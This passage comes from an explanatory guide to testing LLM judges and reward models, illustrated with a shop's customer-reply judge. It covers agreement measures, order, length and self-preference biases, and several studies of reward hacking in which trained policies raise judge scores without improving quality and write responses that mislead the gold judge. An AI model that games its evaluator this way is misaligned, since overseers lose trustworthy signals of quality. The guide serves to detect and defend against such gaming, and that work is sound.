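On reasoning problems that differed from the training data, TextReg scored up to 11.8 points higher than TextGrad, an optimiser without these controls. Fu and colleagues didn't test judge prompts, where a narrow rule may be essential. For example, the 30-day return period for electronics applies to few messages, but the judge needs it. The shop should freeze such rules before using a method designed to remove narrow rules.

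A mathematical bound can also limit how far a prompt's error on new cases exceeds its error on the sample. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use bounds that depend on how probable a language model finds the prompt's text. In a common form, the excess is at most

√((−ln P + ln(n/δ)) / (2n))

Here P is the probability the language model assigns to the prompt's text, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The model has to assign P without using the n cases. The bound then holds for every prompt at once, so it stays valid even when the optimiser searches adaptively.

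These bounds are very loose. Madras and colleagues optimised prompts for detecting hate speech, and "Is this hate speech?" had the tightest bound, with −ln P of 17.4. Its measured test error was 11.2%, but the bound guaranteed only that the error was below 46.8%, hardly better than tossing a coin. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%), and its bound guaranteed nothing because it was above 100%.

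With 200 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula's upper bound on excess error is 25 points even for the four-word prompt. For a 300-token rubric with an average −ln P of 2 per token, the bound is more than 100 points. Such bounds give a reason to prefer short, natural wording, but they are too loose for the shop to estimate how well its judge will do.

### Choosing the size of each set

The team can work out the sizes from d, the smallest gain worth having, and c, the share of pairs on which exactly one of two prompts is right. To estimate c, the team can run the starting prompt and one revision on some labelled pairs. In the example with 18 fixes and 10 new mistakes, c is 28/200, or 14%.

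The test set comes first because it has to show whether the final prompt really beats the starting one. It needs about 8c/d² pairs to detect a true gain of d with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Share of pairs that change | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 4 points | Gain of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 890 | 500 | 220 |
| 14% | 1,240 | 700 | 310 |
| 20% | 1,780 | 1,000 | 440 |

The validation set should be large enough to keep selection bias well below d, and half of d is a reasonable limit. For k prompts and a bias of at most b, the set needs about e_k²·c/(2b²) pairs. With c at 14% and b at 2 points, that is about 240 pairs for 5 prompts and 610 for 20. If labels are scarce, the team should compare fewer prompts. The set may need more pairs if the search is adaptive or if several messages come from the same order.

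With 300 test pairs, the shop can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. Optimising the wording of a prompt rarely takes 500 training pairs, so the team could divide its 1,000 pairs into 150 for training, 250 for validation and 600 for testing. It could then reliably detect a gain of about 4.3 points, as long as it compared only about five prompts on the validation set.

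## Measuring how well the evaluator agrees with people

A large test set lets the shop's team measure agreement precisely, but high agreement doesn't mean the judge catches bad replies. If most replies are good, a judge that approves every one will still agree with staff most of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Staff marked each reply as a pass or fail and also chose between replies. Suppose staff pass 160 of 200 test replies and the judge passes 170, including 150 that staff also pass.

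| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Staff fail | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 150 + 20 replies, or 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that would arise if the judge handed out its 170 passes at random:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would pass a reply 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is 0.14/0.29, or 0.48. A judge that passes everything agrees with staff on 80% of replies, only 5 points less, but its kappa is 0.

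The judge passed half of the 40 replies that staff would have failed, which neither figure shows. If the shop wants the judge to stop bad replies from going out, the share of bad replies it passes is the most relevant measure.

Kappa is simpler to compute for preference pairs, because chance agreement is 50% if the order of the replies is random. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so a judge that agrees with staff on 73.5% of pairs has a kappa of 0.47.

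Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the table, the judge and staff disagree on 15% of replies. Together they gave 330 passes and 70 fails, and two labels drawn at random from those 400 would differ 29% of the time, so alpha is also 0.48. Alpha has the advantage of handling several labellers, missing labels and ordered scales.

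| Measure | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy: the share of preference pairs on which the evaluator picks the reply people preferred | Choosing the better of two drafts, or the better of two judge prompts |
| Cohen's kappa | Deciding whether a pass-or-fail judge is any better than always giving the commonest answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Deciding whether a group of labellers, with or without the judge, shares a standard |
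| Rank correlation, such as Spearman's | Putting many replies, or several AI systems, in order of quality |
| Mean absolute error | Acting on the score itself, for example by sending every reply below 3 to a person |

A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Tuning LLM Judges Hyperparameters*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested judges of different sizes against votes and ratings from Chatbot Arena. Their largest judge (72 billion parameters) matched people's verdicts only 50% of the time, with ties allowed. Yet its ranking of 24 AI models had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from human votes, because mistakes on single comparisons tend to average out over 400 requests. A judge may therefore be reliable enough for the shop to check whether this month's system beats last month's, but not to pick the draft that one customer receives.

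Salinas and colleagues found agreement more useful than rank correlation for comparing judges. Agreement was 0.50 for the 72-billion-parameter judge and 0.48 for one with 32 billion, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Their rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.05, so the two judges couldn't be separated by rank correlation, even though it takes more computation.

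### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Even a perfect judge won't agree with every label, because people make mistakes. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, a staff member's label is right with probability h, and the judge is right with probability j. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

agreement = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)

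If labels are right 85% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.765 + 0.015 = 78% of pairs. Two staff members who are each right 85% of the time agree on 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%. The judge in this example is more accurate than the people it is measured against, even though 78% agreement looks mediocre. A perfect judge would agree with the labels on only 85% of pairs.

The team can also run the calculation backwards. If two people label the same pairs and agree on a share a of them, then

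h = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

and the judge's own accuracy is (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1). With h at 0.85, a judge that agrees with 73.5% of the labels is right about 84% of the time.

Measured agreement also depends on the number of labels per pair. A majority vote of three such people is right 94% of the time, so the same 90%-accurate judge would agree with the majority on 85% of pairs instead of 78%. To compare the judge with a person fairly, the team has to measure both against the same kind of label.

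These formulas assume that the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the human label is wrong. This is rarely exactly true, because some pairs are hard for everyone. Suppose people and the judge are always right on half the pairs, while on the other half people are right 70% of the time and the judge 80%. Average accuracy is still 85% for people and 90% for the judge, but the judge now agrees with a person on 81% of pairs, and two people agree on 79%.

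Shared mistakes can raise agreement much further. If staff and the judge both fall for confident but false replies, and the judge is wrong only on pairs that staff also got wrong, agreement is 95%, compared with 75% if their mistakes never overlap. High agreement can therefore mean that the judge has learned people's errors. Where people disagree because they want different things, there may be no correct answer for h and j to refer to.

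Comparing the judge with people directly is safer than correcting its score, but it needs enough cases. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, on questions about engineering and cooking. The judge agreed with people 62–80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69–77% of the time, which Karouzos and colleagues call comparable. But with 60 questions per subject, a 70% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person.

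### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with people into a yes-or-no test that needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 cases.

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each case, calculate the share of the other people who gave the same label as this person, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
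3. Count how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
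5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the shop's judge matches the other staff better than one colleague does on 12 of 100 pairs, worse on 18, and equally well on 70. The judge's rate is 82% and the colleague's is 88%. The judge wins with an allowance of 20 points (p is about 0.006 before the correction), but not with an allowance of 10 (p is about 0.23). The team should therefore set the allowance before seeing the results. A judge can pass and be somewhat worse than a person.

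Calderon and colleagues applied the test to 120 comparisons from MT-Bench, which three experts had labelled. Given a plain prompt, none of the six models won against even one expert. This included GPT-4o, although it matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. Each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons, so some of these failures may be due to too little data. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, all six models also failed at first. In a later run on samples of 100 cases, adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average share of wins from 0 to 0.77.

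The test works best when the same people label every case, which is difficult for a shop whose staff work shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if the resulting increase in disagreement, measured as 1 − α, is reliably below 10%. In simulations with 200 cases, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

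Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Picking the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, though selection bias probably accounts for part of the increase. Optimising the prompt with GEPA did not help the open-weight models, which passed 18.8% of the time with GEPA and 19.8% with the step-by-step prompt.

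The test's result means little if people hardly agree with each other. A judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. The shop could have any three available staff members label each of 100 test pairs, check their alpha, and then run the test.

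### Order effects

A judge that compares two replies may favour whichever comes first, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4. If the test always puts the reply people preferred in the same position, this bias can make the judge look more accurate than it is.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in its first version. The evaluator was a small network that read a language model's internal state as the model processed two replies. A positive score meant it favoured the first reply. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred reply came first in every test pair. In a rerun, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. For about three-quarters of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first.

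To remove the bias, Kirin scored each pair in both orders. Let s₁ be the score with the preferred reply first and s₂ the score with it second. Then

content part = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

order part = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

If s₁ is 1.8 and s₂ is 0.8, the evaluator picks whichever reply comes first. The order part is 1.3 and the content part is 0.5, so the content still slightly favours the right reply. Accuracy was 64.7% using the content part alone, compared with 63.9% under an earlier correction.

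Randomising the order would have stopped the bias from inflating the score, but the bias would still have affected each verdict, and accuracy would have been only 57.1%. The faulty test also made the wrong checkpoint look best. The order bias peaked after the second round of training and then faded, so accuracy seemed to peak and then collapse. Measured properly, all five checkpoints scored between 63.7% and 65.3%.

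The shop could easily make the same mistake by storing its pairs in columns headed "preferred" and "rejected" and pasting them into the judge prompt in that order. It should run every pair in both orders. An LLM judge that returns only a verdict has no scores to average, so the shop can count a changed verdict as a tie, worth half a point. Suppose the judge picks the same reply in both orders on 160 of 200 pairs, agrees with the human preference on 128 of those, and changes its verdict on the other 40. Its agreement is (128 + 20)/200, or 74%. Leaving out the 40 would give 80%, but the shop still has to choose a reply for those pairs.

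### Length bias

A judge's preference for long replies is a bias only if it is stronger than people's. Salinas and colleagues found that judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer reply. So on their Chatbot Arena data, a judge could agree with people more often just by favouring length.

The same preference for longer answers would not help everywhere. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. They fitted one statistical model to people's choices and another to each LLM judge's, controlling for citations and for how much unique content each answer had. Length had no significant effect on people's choices, but the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork, which was trained specifically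 to judge, showed almost no such preference.

Telling a judge to ignore length may do little. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. They ran every comparison in both orders, so position can't explain the results, but they may not have controlled for every other difference between longer and shorter answers.

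Another approach is to rewrite an answer and see whether the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a November 2026 study from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time. Not every reversal is a mistake, because a longer version may explain more and a shorter one may omit something. The problem isn't confined to GPT-4o, which is an old model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length and position, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several.

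The shop can check for length bias with the labels it already has by measuring agreement separately for pairs in which staff preferred the longer reply and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. If the judge agrees with staff on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second, its overall agreement depends heavily on how often staff preferred the longer reply.

### Self-preference

Judges may also favour text from their own model. This is harder to establish, because the model's answers may actually be better, or the judge may be unable to tell whether they are right. A model that can't solve a maths problem will often accept its own wrong answer, but it might accept the same wrong answer from another source.

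*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats answers from similarly capable models. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this comparison removed nearly all of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still favoured themselves significantly.

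The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 showed no measurable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers the most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down the most.

In medicine, the results are less mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. They also favoured other answers from the same model family by about as much. The effect remained for seven of the eight when the rubric was removed, and it shrank slightly when the judges were told which model had written each answer. Hiding model names or rewriting the rubric would therefore probably not solve the problem. But the outside judges were also models, so their rankings aren't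 a neutral standard of quality.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. They may have favoured their own output, or they may have missed the same faults when judging as when writing. Both problems are equally harmful for a team using a judge.

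Self-preference matters little if the shop's drafts all come from one model, but it matters when the shop is deciding whether to switch models. To check for it, the team could take 100 pairs with one reply from the judge's own model family and one from another. If staff prefer the reply from the judge's family in 50 pairs and the judge prefers it in 65, the judge is favouring its own family beyond what staff's view of quality explains. A judge from a third family would then be a better choice.

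### What the public benchmarks test

RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench each test something narrower than agreement with a particular group of people.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new requests from people, whereas many benchmarks reuse requests from other tests. It has 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Outside the ties section, the evaluator has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best reward model in Xie and colleagues' 2025 comparison reached 86.5%.

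*JudgeBench* (2024) tests prompted, fine-tuned and multi-agent judges, as well as reward models, on 350 pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct and the other is not. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models scored 59–64%. Those scores are out of date, since by late 2025 Qwen3-8B scored more than 75% with either the Arena-Hard prompt or Xie and colleagues' learned rubric. The two results differed by only about ten pairs. A high score shows that a judge can spot errors, but not that it can recognise a tactful reply.

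RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices subtle differences in content and resists attractive style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best barely beat guessing when the wrong response had the more attractive style. That result describes the models of 2024, but the test resembles the shop's problem with charming replies that get the policy wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether a high benchmark rank predicts usefulness in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model guides a system's training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse systems. But Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with performance in use, and *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and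 the quality of trained systems.

These findings can all be true. Across a wide range of evaluators, bad ones score low on benchmarks and train poor systems, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Among the top evaluators, the differences in score are small and may have little relation to how well the trained systems turn out. The shop can use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but it should make the final choice using its own preference pairs. Even then, agreement with people on ordinary replies doesn't show whether an evaluator will stay accurate once a system is trained to score well on it.

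### What to report

Anyone reporting an evaluator's quality should give:

- the exact model, judge prompt and settings, and the decision the evaluator is meant to support
- where the test cases came from, how many there were, and whether anyone used them to write or choose the prompt
- who labelled them, under what instructions, with how many labels per case, and how often the labellers agreed with each other
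- the full table of verdicts against labels, with a chance-corrected measure for pass-or-fail judgements
- the scores of simple alternatives on the same cases, such as passing everything, picking the longer reply, or using the judge with no rubric
- a margin of error, and the number of candidates compared before this one won
- agreement with both orders combined, how often the verdict changed, and how ties were counted
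- agreement on pairs where people preferred the shorter reply, and on each important type of case
- which models wrote the responses, and whether any belong to the judge's own family
- for a judge that is to replace people, the result of a replacement test and the allowance chosen beforehand

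## Testing whether high scores can be gained without quality

Suppose the shop's judge badly overrates one draft reply in 50. On a random sample of replies, this affects only 2% of its scores. But if the shop generates 100 drafts for each message and sends the one with the highest score, there is an 87% chance that the judge overrates at least one of the 100. If overrated drafts get the top scores, most customers will receive a bad reply.

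Training can have the same effect. In over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking, the evaluator's scores for the AI system being trained (the policy) keep rising while its quality as people judge it stalls or falls. This can happen even when the evaluator agrees closely with people on ordinary responses, because the policy's responses change as it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead because the evaluator scores only the policy's own outputs during training.

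### The 2022 scaling study

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can improve before higher scores stop reflecting better quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response, they could use it to find when real improvement stopped.

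They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

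best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the evaluator's errors cancel it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1, with about 150 responses. Choosing from 22,000 responses would reduce the gain to 0.75, even though the smaller reward model's score would be higher than at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

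Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the curve. The first is noise, which causes the same selection bias as choosing among judge prompts. If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings only 0.75 points of quality. Noise of this kind slows improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the decline mostly to the second reason, which is that the policy moves away from the kind of responses in the evaluator's training data. For example, the evaluator may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

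Larger reward models and more training pairs reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models hardly beat chance, which is another reason for the shop not to train one on 500. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. The study used GPT-3 models and no human judges, so it does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

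Later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, so a team can't avoid the problem by doing without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that it can't exceed

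σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of preference pairs, σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all responses that suit a given request. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks lowering quality. More data raises it very slowly. With p at 1, going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 adds 14%.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 pairs. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990). The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

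### How PReMISE audits a rubric

Roy and colleagues designed PReMISE to find and repair weaknesses in a rubric. From each of four preference datasets, they used 1,000 pairs to derive the criteria, 500 for the audit, and a separate 3,000 to test how often a judge using the rubric agreed with people.

A language model discovers criteria by listing 5 to 15 qualities on which the responses in each pair differ and scoring both responses on each quality. A model then merges similar criteria, but only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, which keeps accuracy about biology separate from accuracy about databases. After up to ten rounds of merging, the program keeps criteria with enough support and picks a varied set. On the UltraFeedback dataset, merging reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Only 40 of the 711 combined ten or more of the original criteria, and 20 of those 40 went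 into the rubric.

The audit has four parts.

- **Structure:** three models check that each criterion measures one thing, doesn't contradict itself, has clear limits, states concrete conditions for high and low scores, and needs only information the judge has.
- **Reliability:** this covers alpha between three judges, how often one judge's verdict changes over five runs, and how stable its scores are when a model rewords the criterion.
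- **Preference fit:** this covers how often the criteria apply, how many independent qualities they measure, and how accurately a judge using them predicts people's choices.
- **Robustness:** one model tries to write responses that score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. The judge scores them, and another model, which can't see the scores, labels each high-scoring response as genuine or as an exploit.

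The verified fool rate measures robustness. It is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the last model labels as exploits. If 300 of 500 attempts score 7 or more and the last model labels 200 of those as exploits, the rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

Roy and colleagues compared PReMISE with five other ways of producing a rubric, including Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI. AgentEval works from a task description, and the other methods all use preference data. The table shows the rubrics before any repair.

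| Method | Structure, out of 5 | Alpha between judges | Share of criteria that apply to a request | Verified fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 63% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 3% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 40% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 75% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 82% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
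| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 58% | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No method leads on every measure. Inverse Constitutional AI had the second-highest agreement between judges and the highest fool rate, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate. Agreement between judges does not protect against exploits, because several judges can give the same undeserved score.

The fool rates are more useful for comparing rubrics than for estimating risk. People who checked the responses labelled as exploits confirmed only 72.7% of them, so the rates may be too high. The rates may also understate the risk, because a stronger attacker could find weaknesses that this one missed.

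### Two repairs

PReMISE's first repair keeps only the criteria that usually favour the preferred response. This step raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with the other methods. It did little for robustness, as the fool rate fell only from 46.4% to 43.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, the repaired rubric did worse than no rubric.

The second repair uses a model to propose new wording for a criterion, based on cases that the judge scored correctly and incorrectly under it, including undeserved high scores. The revision might state when the criterion applies, cap the score when something essential is missing, or replace a vague term with something the judge can observe. For example, the shop's criterion "explains the returns policy clearly" could reward a clear account of a policy the shop doesn't have. The team could add "score at most 3 if any time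 limit or charge differs from the written policy".

An acceptance gate then compares the old and new wording on held-out development cases. The new wording must satisfy both conditions:

fool rate (new) < fool rate (old)

reliability (new) ≥ reliability (old) − δ

With δ set to zero, meaning the gate allowed no loss in alpha, the edits cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Alpha still fell from 0.531 to 0.519 in the audit, presumably because the audit and the gate checked different cases. When Roy and colleagues ignored reliability, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. Accuracy stayed at about 65% both times, so the edits made the judge harder to fool but no better on ordinary pairs. Using both repairs brought the average fool rate to about 38%.

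So more than a third of the attempts still succeeded. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired rubrics, so it isn't clear how much a lower fool rate helps in training. A policy in training can make far more than 500 attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

### High agreement, poor training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did train policies against their judges. As in the 2022 study, one model acted as the gold standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, reasoned first. They then trained three small language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and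 had the gold judge score these models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

| Judge used in training | Alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.859 | Become very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.893 | Become very high |
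| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.851 | Stay well below the training judge's scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.860 | Stay well below the training judge's scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed data didn't predict how well its policies would do. The two 4B judges differed by less than 0.01 in alpha, yet their policies ended up with very different gold scores. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than either 4B judge did, but its policies still collapsed. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

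A policy can gain high scores without quality even when it is trained against a judge that has learned the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from such a policy and found that the responses misled the gold judge instead of doing what the user asked. The gold judge still gave them high scores after several rewrites of its prompt aimed at this behaviour. The responses also misled GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

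The smaller judges had copied the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably shared its blind spots. In any study that uses a model as its gold standard, a shared blind spot can look like quality. The policies' gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply, so a sudden jump in score is a good reason to read the outputs.

A judge's explanations may help show whether high scores can be gained without quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. Among correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's came with the wrong reasons, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. This comparison involves only two judges, and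 Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. Still, the shop could easily compare its judge's explanations with the reasons its staff wrote for about 100 training pairs.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward worse responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

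The panel then compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were longer and less accurate. In the rubrics analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Similarly, a shop rubric that gives credit for mentioning returns, delivery and guarantees would encourage replies that cover all three when the customer asked about only one.

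### A trial optimisation run

Before relying on an evaluator, a team should optimise against it on a small scale and have people look at the results.

1. **Fix the evaluator and the stopping rule.** If the team chooses the rule after seeing the results, it can always find a reason to continue.
2. **Optimise in the way the team plans to, and harder.** If the shop means to pick the best of 16 drafts, it should also test 64 and 256. Passing this trial doesn't clear an evaluator for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n, but that success in reinforcement learning also depends on the training set-up.
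3. **Collect fresh human labels.** Staff compare each chosen reply with an ordinary draft for the same new message, without seeing the scores, the rubric or which reply is which. They also pass or fail the replies with the highest scores, where exploits are most likely to turn up.
4. **Apply the stopping rule.** The team uses the strongest optimisation that passes, and if none passes, it doesn't optimise against the evaluator.

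For the shop, 200 comparisons and 50 top-scoring replies at each of four settings would take staff about 17 hours, at a minute each. The results might look like this:

| Drafts per message | Average judge score | Staff prefer the chosen draft | Failures among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 61% | 3 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 67% | 4 |
| 64 | 8.1 | 64% | 9 |
| 256 | 8.5 | 55% | 17 |

Under a rule to stop as soon as staff preference falls below its previous best or staff fail more than 5 of the top 50, the shop would use 16 drafts. The judge's score rises all the way down the table, so it gives no reason to stop. The drop from 67% to 64% could be chance, but the shop shouldn't wait for proof, because stopping too late could affect every customer, while stopping too early gives up a little quality.

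A trial of reinforcement learning has to run as long as the planned training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Over-optimisation appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. A trial of 100 steps would have caught only two of the six. Over-optimisation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good responses, so a bias towards politeness or thoroughness is especially risky for the shop.

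Wang and colleagues date the start of over-optimisation to the first step where two measures both pass a threshold: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring outputs that use the shortcut. A real team has no unbiased score, but a second judge can partly replace it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference between their scores may only mean one judge is more lenient. If the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, the team should pause and collect human labels.

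Mahmoud and colleagues use a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and they then measure the probability it assigns to the same responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. The team can use either check to decide when to ask for labels, but neither can replace the labels, as Liu and colleagues' gold judge showed.

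If the evaluator fails its test, the team should repair it before using it for training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) recommends for rubrics. The evaluator's training set can include the replies that fooled it, and the repaired version needs a new test on unused messages.

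## Updating the evaluator when responses or standards change

An evaluator that works well in March can disagree with staff too often by June. This can happen when customers start asking about new products, the shop's managers change the returns policy, or the provider replaces the judge model with a newer version. These changes need different fixes.

### Finding the cause

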